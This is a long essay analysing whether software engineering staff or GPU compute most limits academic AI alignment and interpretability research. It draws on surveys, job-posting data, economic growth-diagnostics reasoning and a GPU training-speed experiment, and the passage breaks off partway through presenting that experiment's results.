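# Engineering Staff or Compute: What Limits Academic AI Alignment Research

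## The claim and how it can be tested

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Here the term also covers broader AI safety research at universities. A large part of it is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how that produces its behaviour. AI companies and non-profit institutes do much of this work, and university groups also do a good deal of it. A university group typically has a professor, a few doctoral students and perhaps a postdoc.

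An academic alignment group needs researchers, compute, and people to build and run its software. Compute is processing capacity for training and running models, usually counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor, or GPU, reserved or used for one hour). The claim is that a lack of software engineering holds these groups back most, so a funder would get more research by paying for professional software engineers than by spending the same money on GPU time or another postdoc. The claim holds only if an engineer would add more research than anything else the money could buy. Showing that a group could use an engineer is not enough, because nearly every group could.

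### Who does the research, and what an engineer does for them

AI safety research has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It classified 2,328 as AI safety papers, and their yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a retrievable full text, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth comes from elsewhere. Much of that growth presumably comes from ordinary university departments, though the count does not sort authors by type of employer.

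Other counts give similar results. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are among the biggest producers of safety research in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which uses a broad definition of safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 papers, found that elite universities were at the centre of the network, with the most ties to other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published more than any university but collaborated less.

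A research software engineer (RSE) builds and maintains software for research, usually as an employee of a university or research institute. *What is an RSE?*, from the American association US-RSE, includes researchers who spend a lot of their time programming. The University of Bristol's *What is Research Software Engineering?* defines RSEs more narrowly, as people whose job is to develop software for research and who spend more time on software than on research, even if their contracts say "postdoctoral researcher". The narrower definition suits the claim better, because "engineering support" has to mean something beyond the code that students and postdocs already write.

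Northeastern University's advertisement for a *Research Software Engineer* on an interpretability platform gives an idea of the work. The duties included scheduling, user quotas, load testing, deployment and adding new open-source models. Few people can have had the background the university wanted, which combined deep experience of interpretability methods and command of the internals of PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks, with only one to two years as a software engineer.

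### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know which parts of a language model make it refuse harmful requests. The model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and study the model's internals.

The student first has to load it. At two bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and a common research GPU holds 80, so the software must split the model across several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this by dividing the weights among all available GPUs, which then compute together. This step uses almost entirely engineering time: matching library versions, finding out why one GPU runs out of memory. It can still burn GPU-hours, since the cluster counts a GPU as reserved while somebody debugs.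 (A group can skip the step by sending its experiment to a shared service that already has the model running, the approach of *NNsight and NDIF* (2024).)

The next step is to record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces and passes on as the model processes text. A model of this size might have 80 layers and activations 8,192 numbers wide, which comes to about 1.3 megabytes for every token (a word or piece of a word). Ten thousand texts of a thousand tokens each would fill 13 terabytes, but if the student needs only the last token of each text, 13 gigabytes is enough. This step takes little GPU time. The engineering work is in capturing the right numbers and keeping the amount of data manageable.

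The student then intervenes, and the standard technique is activation patching. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines this as replacing one component's output with the value it had on a different input and measuring how the model's answer changes. The student might run "How do I poison a well?", swap in an activation from "How do I dig a well?", and see whether the refusal disappears. Writing the patch takes engineering time, especially when the model is split across several GPUs. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, earlier tools could not combine recording with interventions in several layers without losing the speed gained by splitting the model, which left such methods largely unusable on multi-GPU models above 10 billion parameters. The difficulty is real, though the paper may overstate the older tools' faults because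 it presents its own system as the remedy.

The GPU-hours go to repeating this at scale. Patching 80 layers at 20 token positions takes 1,600 runs for one pair of prompts, and 500 pairs take 800,000. Engineering matters here too, because the code determines how many runs the GPUs process at once and whether a crashed job resumes or starts over. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) combined two scaling techniques in a tool for translating activations into words, and reproduced key published results with substantially less compute. That saving could be credited to engineering or to research, though an RSE would not have produced the tool without the paper's ideas.

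Last, the student checks the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. When validation fails, the researcher returns to an earlier stage. Checking takes mostly the researcher's judgement, plus GPU-hours for the reruns. It also takes engineering time if nobody has kept the code runnable.

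Much of the engineering comes early and takes about the same work for ten prompts as for ten thousand, while GPU-hours grow with the number of runs.

### What "binding" means

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem, because many things are wrong and a government can fix only a few. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argued for starting with the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would raise growth most. This need not be the worst distortion. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country, where removing the tax would change little because the industry is so small. Similarly, a research group can be very short of something and still produce little more if it gets it.

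For a research group, then, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise research output most for the same money. The simplest way to formalise this is to assume fixed proportions. Let E be the engineer-weeks a group has in a year and C its GPU-hours, and let each experiment need a engineer-weeks and b GPU-hours. The number of experiments is then

Y = min(E/a, C/b)

A hypothetical group has 40 engineer-weeks and 20,000 GPU-hours, and each of its experiments needs 2 engineer-weeks and 500 GPU-hours. It has enough engineering time for 20 experiments and enough compute for 40, so it completes 20 and leaves half its GPU-hours unused. One more engineer-week would add half an experiment, while one more GPU-hour would add nothing. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of a limited input its shadow price. Hiring keeps increasing output until the group has 80 engineer-weeks,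 when both inputs would run out together.

Engineers can also change b, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose a second invented group also has 40 engineer-weeks but only 5,000 GPU-hours. It can run 10 experiments, which take 20 of the weeks. Compute is the limit, so the formula gives engineering a shadow price of zero. But if the group spends 10 of its spare weeks on faster code, and this halves the GPU-hours per experiment to 250, the GPUs allow 20 experiments and the remaining 30 engineer-weeks allow 15. Output rises from 10 to 15 with no new hardware. Busy GPUs therefore do not refute the claim. GPUs may also sit idle because nobody had an experiment worth running, so idle GPUs do not prove it.

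Once the inputs can partly replace each other, the comparison has to be in money. Write output as a general function Y of E and C, and let w_E be the cost of an engineer-week and w_C the cost of a GPU-hour. Engineering is the tighter of the two constraints when

(∂Y/∂E)/w_E > (∂Y/∂C)/w_C

that is, when the marginal dollar buys more output as engineering than as compute. For a group short of compute, this turns into something a funder could estimate. If one more engineer-week cuts the GPU-hours per experiment by a small fraction g, output rises by about g × C/b, while one more GPU-hour raises it by 1/b. The condition becomes

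g × C × w_C > w_E

Hiring an engineer saves money if each week of work cuts the compute bill by more than the week costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer-week costs $3,000 and a GPU-hour costs $2. A group that uses 5,000 GPU-hours spends $10,000 on compute, so each week of engineering would have to save 30% of that. For a group that uses 200,000 GPU-hours, a saving of 0.75% is enough. In the earlier example, the second group's ten weeks of optimisation made sense only because the weeks were spare. At these prices, those weeks were worth $30,000, while the GPU-hours for five more experiments would have cost $5,000.

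This weakens the simplest form of the claim. Optimisation is a poor investment for a small group unless many groups share the result, or the software stays useful for years, which the formula does not account for. The stronger case for engineers in a small group is the first example, where experiments are delayed until somebody gets them working. Prices also depend on who is paying, since a GPU-hour from a free allocation costs the group nothing but costs the funder the full amount.

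### Four tests

Nobody observes these marginal gains directly. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to look for indirect signs of a binding constraint. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies the first paper's four tests to skilled labour, which is close to the case of engineers.

| Test | What to expect if engineering binds | Evidence that bears on it |
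|---|---|---|
| The input has a high shadow price | Groups pay a premium for engineers or wait a long time for them, while GPUs stand idle | Pay, unfilled posts, waiting lists, cluster usage records, surveys of what researchers would buy |
| Output moves when the input increases | Groups that gain engineers produce more; groups that gain only GPU-hours do not | Programmes that lend engineers, free-compute programmes, experiments on training speed |
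| People try to get round the shortage | Students build infrastructure, groups pool software or hand the coding to AI | Shared services, use of coding agents, accounts of how students spend their time |
| Those who need the input most do worst | Projects heavy in engineering are rare in universities | Published work by topic and model size |

The price test helps distinguish a shortage of something from a merely low stock of it. Santos and Hani use the example of the Mexican state of Chiapas, where workers had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker. A binding skills shortage should have pushed their pay up, but they earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. A university with few RSEs may likewise just have little demand for them. However, pay is a poor guide in universities, because fixed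 salary scales can hold it down however scarce engineers are. Santos and Hani make the same point about capped interest rates and subsidised electricity, and recommend estimating a shadow price instead. For engineers, that means looking at queues and vacancies.

The most direct test is whether a group's research output changes when it gets more engineers or GPU-hours. This would be close to decisive if funders assigned these resources at random, but they rarely do. A group that wins an engineer in a competition might have done well anyway.

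Workarounds are easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether they result from a shortage of engineers or of compute. A student who studies a small model to avoid multi-GPU software also avoids the cost of the GPUs, so the choice could reflect either shortage. When a student spends months building a tool that other groups already have, that is better evidence of an engineering shortage, because more GPU-hours would not have helped.

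The last test, called "camels and hippos", looks at which kinds of projects are common. In a desert, animals that need little water thrive and those that need a lot are scarce. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that earlier trained tools like theirs had reached models of at most 20 billion parameters, but a shortage of engineering or of compute could explain this equally well. It would be more informative to compare projects that need much engineering and little compute, such as a long-lived software library, with projects that need the reverse, such as running a standard training script hundreds of times. Gaps in the literature are weak evidence by themselves. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concern AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, but that area is young, and a lot of safety work never goes to conferences.

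Rodrik concedes that one can never be sure of having found the right constraint. He defends the method because it forces people who recommend a remedy to say which constraint they think binds and what evidence they have for it.

### The rival candidates

Santos and Hani insist that nobody can tell whether an input is limiting output by looking at it alone, because it does so only if it is scarcer than the inputs used with it. Compute is the obvious alternative to engineering, but there are at least four others, and each would add a term to the formula. If the professor in the first invented group can properly supervise only 15 experiments a year, output drops from 20 to 15, and adding engineers or GPUs will not raise it.

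Researchers with good ideas may be the scarcest input. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement, and that current ways of decomposing a network lack solid theoretical foundations. Engineers can make such a method run faster without fixing its foundations. Ideas and engineering are also easy to confuse in the data. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a Georgetown University survey of US AI researchers, reports hiring researchers and hiring engineers as a single "talent" figure.

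Research managers choose between projects, supervise junior staff and end unpromising work. At a university, the manager is usually the professor, who also teaches and writes grant applications. If management is the main constraint, hiring another engineer makes the problem slightly worse, because the manager has one more person to supervise.

A lack of data can also limit academic alignment research. The work may need human judgements of model answers, or examples of models misbehaving in real use, and companies hold most of those examples.

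Access to models is a third possible limit. Researchers cannot do activation patching on a model that its developer offers only through a text interface. When the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for a shared research platform, it described access to the internal computations of cutting-edge models as "currently unavailable in academia". Open-weight models remove the legal barrier, but a group may still be unable to get a 70-billion-parameter model to run. That group is short of engineering or compute, though a survey of what researchers lack could record the problem as a shortage of engineering, compute or access.

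## What AI researchers and safety organisations say they lack

The simplest way to find out which resource researchers most need more of is to ask what they would buy with more money. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in the United States this question in a 2022 survey. AI safety organisations have also described their shortages, mostly in interviews and job advertisements. Both kinds of evidence suggest a greater shortage of people than of hardware. It is much less clear whether the people they lack are software engineers, and very little of the evidence comes from university alignment groups.

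### The Georgetown survey

Gelles and colleagues listed every author with a US affiliation and a known email address who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. That gave them 27,172 names. To reach more people in industry, they added 3,894 from a sample of LinkedIn profiles of machine-learning engineers and technical staff at AI start-ups. They sent most invitations in June 2022.

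The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and the analysis used both. If everyone on the two lists was invited, about 1.7% answered. Of those who finished the survey, 274 worked in universities, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

A response rate that low is a problem if the people who answered differ from those who did not, and a survey about resources may well attract researchers who feel short of them. CSET left 47 responses gathered through its own contacts out of the main analysis, and adding them back changed none of the core results. This is only mildly reassuring, since these contacts may be just as unrepresentative. On the mailing list, which includes people who never replied, 35% of the email domains belonged to the world's top 50 universities and 32% to universities ranked below 200.

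The questionnaire had 30 to 35 closed questions and one open question, and the median respondent took eight minutes. Some questions were about the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to the respondent's field and the one that had used the most compute. These were the same project for 67% of respondents. 90% of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to the success of the project that had contributed most to their field, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

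The 90% is the survey's most striking number, but it reveals little about constraints. Every project needs skilled people, including projects that have plenty of them. The wording also covers the respondent's own abilities, which most people will rate generously. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, which summarises the full Georgetown report, CSET itself warned of self-interest and self-importance when researchers predicted what would drive AI progress. (Respondents expected better algorithms, which are what many of them work on, to matter more in the next decade than in the last, and compute to matter less.)

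Gelles and colleagues came closer to measuring a binding constraint when they asked respondents what their first spending priority would be if the budget of their current or most recent AI project doubled. Hiring people was the first choice of 52%. About a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

Even these answers depend on what researchers have to pay for. Of the academics, 82% used their own institution's hardware, and 46% used nothing else. A researcher whose university already provides GPUs has less reason to spend a grant on them, even if a funder who had to pay for both would get more research from GPUs than from another postdoc.

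Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. The table shows which cause respondents reported more often. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the two causes were really equally common.

| Comparison | Rejecting a project | Revising a project | Abandoning a project |
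|---|---|---|---|
| Data and compute | Data (p < .001) | Data (p < .001) | Data (p < .001) |
| Researchers and compute | Researchers (p < .001) | No clear difference (p = .773) | Researchers (p < .001) |
| Data and researchers | No clear difference (p = 1.0) | Data (p = .038) | No clear difference (p = .497) |

The p-values come from Mann-Whitney U tests, which compare ranked answers, and are corrected for the number of comparisons. The test treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, but here each respondent rated all three causes. A paired test would have suited the data better, though using an unpaired one is more likely to have hidden differences than to have created them.

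About 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Compute therefore seems to influence how researchers carry out a project more than whether they start it. For example, an interpretability group that planned to study a 70-billion-parameter model might use a smaller one and still publish a paper, but with a weaker result.

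### Researchers or engineers?

The 52% "talent" figure is the sum of two options, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers". CSET has published the questionnaire, the analysis code and many charts, but outsiders cannot split the figure because research-ethics restrictions kept CSET from releasing the raw answers.

About 20% of respondents chose compute first, so for engineers alone to beat it, nearly four in ten of the people who wanted to hire would have had to choose engineers. That is quite possible, especially with industry respondents in the sample. But the claim about academic groups also requires engineers to come ahead of researchers, which would take over half of the hiring answers. In universities, where grants mostly pay for students and postdocs, "hiring researchers" was probably the more common answer, though this is a guess.

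The questions about changed plans don't show whether a lack of engineering staff affected projects, because they covered only the availability of researchers. A respondent who had given up on a project because nobody could get the software to work had no suitable answer to choose.

Only one survey question has a separate figure for technical staff. Asked which of five kinds of government help they would find useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data, 148 technical staff and 124 guidelines and standards. Compute got 1.8 times as many votes as staff, but this is only weak evidence against the claim. Respondents could choose several options, so the totals show how many people wanted each kind of help, not how much they valued it. Gelles and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have taken "technical staff" to mean outsiders their research group had not vetted. If so,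 some professors who did not choose that option might still be very glad to hire an engineer themselves.

Of the 85 people who answered the open question, 38 mentioned compute and 23 mentioned talent or the workforce. A few wanted any government computing resource to come with technical staff, because moving to an unfamiliar system takes time. One asked for "technical staff who can manage the transition and guide development". Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita made a similar point in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They said a large government computer with limited technical support would not be enough, because somebody has to maintain it, update it and help people use it. On this view, engineers and GPUs are complements, as in the fixed-proportions formula, and a funder who pays for only one of them wastes part of the money.

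### Researchers who have already adapted

The Georgetown team had expected researchers to put compute above everything else. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that the result was different mainly because academics without much compute had already moved into subfields and projects that need little of it, and so no longer worried about it. They added that more compute might still help the next set of researchers or make new problems solvable.

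Research groups that lack compute may choose projects that need little of it, and so not report a shortage. This explanation weakens the survey as evidence against a compute shortage, but it doesn't strengthen the case for engineers, because groups adapt to a lack of engineers in the same way. A professor with no engineer chooses projects that one doctoral student can code alone. After five years of such projects, the group's members may truthfully report that software is not holding them back.

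CSET found that respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive project were more concerned about future access, and academics at the top of the range were more worried than any other group. Heavy users also more often made compute their first budget priority. Perhaps people who care about compute choose work that needs it, or they discover the shortage only once they try to work at scale. Gelles and colleagues warn that, in either case, offering compute to everybody may widen the gap, because those who already use a lot are best placed to take it up.

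Alignment groups probably fall all along that range. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of AI safety and ethics researchers, put the cost of computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys under 500 hours, which is very light use. A week of an engineer's time spent speeding up the code, at the $3,000 assumed earlier, would cost more than three times the whole compute bill, so it could not pay for itself within one such paper. The figure is one person's estimate, made to show how much more expensive studies with human participants are. The most direct constraints on those studies were time, money and good participants, which extra engineers or GPUs would do little to provide.

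The survey's age is a bigger difficulty. CSET ran it in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample included 143 people working on natural language processing, the field that includes language models, and 151 working on computer vision. Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's full report on the survey, argued in a 2023 opinion piece that policy should respond to the whole AI field and not only to "a few important but anomalous language models". That was a fair reading of the results, but much alignment and interpretability research now studies those models, so they are no longer an exception for the groups discussed here. Gelles and colleagues name language modellers as one of several groups with distinctive needs, and say that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about any of them.

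Even in 2022, academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access (p = .004). They were not significantly more worried about the future, and they reported similar GPU-hours for their most demanding project (p = .200), although GPU-hours do not account for older or slower GPUs. The gap has widened since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, more than fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time. A group that studies finished open-weight models does not need to match that growth in training compute, but it still has to load the models, and four GPUs limit which ones it can load, however good its software is.

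Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* asked practitioners for their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Limits on human feedback were named by 30%, evaluation by 24%, gaps in the theory of how models work by 22%, and compute and resources by 15%. Prolific sells human feedback, so the top result deserves somewhat less weight, but this commercial interest is less likely to explain the low rank of compute. None of the four answers is a shortage of engineers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, compute was the most frequently mentioned limit, raised in 11 interviews compared with 5 for data. Those interviewees were discussing what might stop AI systems from doing AI research by themselves, which is a very different question from what a professor would spend a grant on.

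### What AI companies and safety organisations report

The idea that AI safety work is limited by a lack of engineers comes largely from AI companies. In 2021 an Anthropic employee published an appeal to software engineers, saying that a shortage of great engineers limited the company's safety work, although it could also use more researchers and operations staff. Several other safety organisations shared this view.

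Until OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 gave them something to experiment on, but the experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size. Anthropic drew no firm line between researchers and engineers, since even a prototype needed serious engineering. It was looking for people who could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work.

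This account is convincing as history, but it does not apply easily to a university. A well-funded company can buy more GPU time almost as soon as it has the money, but good engineers take months to find, so it is likely to run short of engineers. A professor with four GPUs and a small grant may lack both engineers and GPU time. Anthropic also needed software to build its own models. A group that downloads an open-weight model and studies it with public libraries can leave most of that software to other people.

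Job advertisements provide more recent evidence. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security vacancies listed between March 2023 and March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. The board tags each vacancy with the main skills it needs, and a vacancy can have more than one tag.

| Employer | Vacancies | Research | Software engineering | Both |
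|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 39.2% | 17.2% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48.2% | 23.6% | 15.5% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 46.6% | at most 21% | 9.8% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | at most 19.7% | 10% |

The two upper limits are inferences. Software engineering is not on the list of the most common skills for those employers, so its share cannot be higher than that of the last skill listed. Even if the share for universities were at its upper limit, they would have asked for software engineers only about half as often as AI companies did.

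Universities may want more engineers than these figures suggest, because a group that cannot afford an engineer does not advertise for one. Universities may also advertise engineering posts on their own websites, where a job board for AI safety would miss them. The figures do show that AI companies' demand for engineers is a poor guide to hiring in universities. Much of the companies' demand may not be for research. In late 2025 MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that frontier companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. The product work calls for senior software engineers, and companies mostly recruit them from their existing staff.

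Small safety organisations are more like university groups, at least in size. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 interviews that MATS held in early 2024. MATS sorted the people employers wanted into types, including "iterators", who run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, and "amplifiers", who support other people's research, for example by managing it. Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted iterators, followed by machine-learning engineers. Those with ten to thirty staff most wanted amplifiers, followed by iterators.

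This is probably the safety field's best evidence for the claim. In a team about as big as a professor's group, engineers ranked second, and managers became the priority once the team had grown. Still, people who run experiments ranked first, and universities give that work to doctoral students. The rankings are also two and a half years old, and AI systems wrote much less of the code then.

Since then employers have put more weight on seniority. For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers. They had most trouble finding people who could lead work independently. BlueDot says these employers want engineers who have shipped good code in a demanding company, can turn a vague requirement into a working system and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. It also says that small organisations cannot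 match the salaries of big technology companies. The people MATS interviewed had noticed that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who tended to accept poor code without question. These interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI said they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. They did not name engineers, but this is only weak evidence that engineers are easy to find, because many of these organisations presumably do policy work and need few engineers.

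### Research managers as the scarcer input

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 most often emphasise a lack of supervision. According to MATS, many talented junior researchers are entering AI safety, but organisations cannot take them on because too few senior people can guide them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people before the quality drops, and more funding does not change that. Organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision and turn away promising candidates who need more.

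80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". It says these posts are hard to fill because a research manager needs some knowledge of AI safety research, good people skills and management experience, and most people drawn to the field would rather do research themselves. The job doesn't require an outstanding researcher, and project managers and executive coaches can do it well.

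If supervision is the limit, an engineer may help or hurt, depending on how much guidance the engineer needs. The professor in the earlier example could supervise 15 experiments a year. Suppose each experiment takes 20 hours of the professor's time, out of 300 available. A junior engineer who needs an hour a week takes up about 50 of the 300 hours, which lowers the limit to 12 or 13 experiments. But suppose 5 of the 20 hours go on broken code and questions about the cluster. A senior engineer who handles all of that and needs almost no supervision raises the limit to 20 experiments without any added management. The numbers are invented, but they show why a shortage of senior engineers is hard to tell apart from a shortage of managers from outside, since both are a lack of someone experienced enough to take work off the person in charge.

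The evidence for a shortage of managers is also thinner than the number of reports suggests. 80,000 Hours based its account on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, though it says other leaders have told it similar things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material collected in late April 2026, concludes that research managers are particularly hard to find. Its author, who also wrote the analysis of job postings, warns that the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS outside the section on grantmaking. The three accounts therefore come largely from the same source. MATS trains junior researchers and tries to place them in jobs, so it can see closely how few supervisors there are, but it perhaps sees other shortages less clearly.

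In separate interviews for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), staff at safety organisations gave more mixed answers about how hard it was to hire for operations, organisation-building and research management. Some found it very hard, but the leader of one small, established research organisation did not count it among the main problems, having just filled an operations post through a personal recommendation. Most of these organisations worked on governance or on building up the field, so the interviews provide little evidence about technical research.

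The safety organisations have money and applicants, but they say they cannot grow because they cannot find enough people to supervise new staff. Supervision may plausibly limit universities too, since a professor has a fixed number of hours and most members of a university group are still learning. But a professor with three doctoral students and no funding for a fourth is in a different position. If the three students spend half their time on software, the group could gain a good deal from an engineer long before it needs a manager.

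Research groups also need judgement, which a manager supplies only in part. Two interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that AI systems could produce ideas fairly easily and that the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. MATS's interviewees called this ability in people research taste, and described it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. If they are right, cheaper engineering mainly lets a group test more ideas, and the gain depends on how many of those ideas are worth testing.

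### What is known about university alignment groups

MATS chose its interviewees from funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profit and for-profit safety organisations, and government bodies, but not from universities. The Georgetown survey reached many academics but did not ask which of them worked on alignment. Nobody appears to have surveyed academic alignment groups about whether they most lack engineers, compute or something else. AE Studio did survey alignment researchers, but the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* concern other matters, such as how highly the community values intelligence compared with a strong work ethic.

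*Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) provides some evidence from university teaching. Experts in its roundtable discussions complained that they did not have enough GPUs for their courses. Many also wanted professional computing staff to maintain the systems and help individual users. One said that GPU clusters are not enough, because a university also needs somebody who can use them well. Teachers need many small jobs to run reliably for beginners, which is a different task from supporting a few researchers with difficult jobs. Still, the comment comes from inside universities, and from people who asked for staff even though they were also short of GPUs.

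The closest thing to a survey of academic alignment groups is *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, an informal post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The post asks how much demand there is for an independent organisation that would run a cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers. According to the post, groups outside industry struggle to get compute and spend many researcher-hours managing small numbers of servers. It attributes this to university bureaucracy over hiring, engineers' wages and procurement, and to a lack of economies of scale.

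That description fits the claim well, since having researchers look after servers is a typical workaround for missing engineers. But it was the author's starting assumption, not a finding. The proposed organisation would have supplied both GPUs and the people to run them, so even strong demand for it would not have shown which the groups needed more.

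## How far better software stretches a few academic GPUs

Surveys don't easily distinguish a need for GPUs from a need for people who can run them. An experiment can do this better by measuring how much more work the same GPUs do after someone sets up the software well. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) at Brown University timed the training of nine well-known models on the kinds of GPU that universities own, first with default settings and then with the best settings they could find.

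### The GPUs academics have

To choose realistic hardware, they first asked academics what was available to them. They circulated a questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by several universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relied on this survey in November 2026, so newer figures are probably scarce.

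The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of all respondents, 85% had no cloud-computing budget, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. Owning GPUs looks much cheaper than renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s (data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each) costs under $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But their itemised quotes cover only parts, and a university also pays for electricity and staff to run the machine.

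Two thirds of respondents (66%) rated their access to GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower, though a 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to". Some complained about problems other than the number of GPUs. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a job to start, and another had several machines that weren't connected to each other.

The survey had only 50 volunteers, so its results are imprecise, and unhappy researchers may have been more likely to respond. None of its 19 questions covered engineering help or the software settings people used.

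### How the experiment worked

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model starts from random parameters and learns from a large body of text or images. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, the software calculates gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, and a procedure called the optimiser updates the parameters.

A single full training run of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, would have used most of the project's 2,000 GPU-hours, so Khandelwal and colleagues estimated training times from a small part of each run. They doubled the batch size until the GPU ran out of memory and kept the largest batch that fitted. If this was smaller than the batch in the original training run, the software added up the gradients from several small batches before each update, which gives the same result as one large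 batch. After a warm-up, they timed three passes and three updates, then multiplied up to the original number of steps, which is 143,000 for Pythia-1B. They repeated this for nearly 3,000 configurations.

Real runs also lose time to loading data, saving progress and recovering from crashes. These losses affect default and tuned runs alike, so the ratio between the two is more reliable than the number of days. Neither figure includes the hours a student spends getting the software to run.

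The default runs used the software as it came. For the tuned runs, the team always switched on three techniques that speed up training at no cost to the user:

- Compilation translates the model's general-purpose code into instructions optimised for the GPU.
- Custom kernels are hand-written GPU routines that replace the standard code for particular layers. The best known is FlashAttention, for the layers in which a model compares tokens with one another.
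- TF32 arithmetic makes the GPU ignore the last 13 bits of each 32-bit number when it multiplies. This is much faster and does not harm training.

They then tried combinations of three further techniques that save memory but slow training. Activation checkpointing keeps only some of the activations and recalculates the others when computing the gradients. Normally every GPU holds its own copy of the parameters, gradients and optimiser data. In a common set-up these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 110 gigabytes for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is more memory than any GPU in the experiment had. Sharding instead splits this data among the GPUs and copies pieces between them when needed. Offloading moves some of the data to the computer's main memory, which is larger but slow to reach.

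Saving memory can also speed up training, because it makes room for larger batches that use the GPU more fully. With several GPUs, the best combination cut training time by up to 71% compared with the three free techniques alone. But the median combination was 1.7 times slower than using no memory-saving technique, and on a single GPU all of them slowed the Pythia models down. Some were also incompatible with the free techniques. For example, compilation did not work with DeepSpeed, one of the two sharding libraries. People usually make such choices from experience, which a group would hope to get from an engineer. The Brown team instead used an automatic search of up to 22 combinations.

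### What tuning achieved

In the cases where the default settings worked, the Pythia models trained 4.3 times as fast on average with tuned settings. The 160- and 410-million-parameter models sped up roughly three- to eightfold, but Pythia-1B only two- to threefold. On four A100s, Pythia-1B's training time fell from 41 days to 18.

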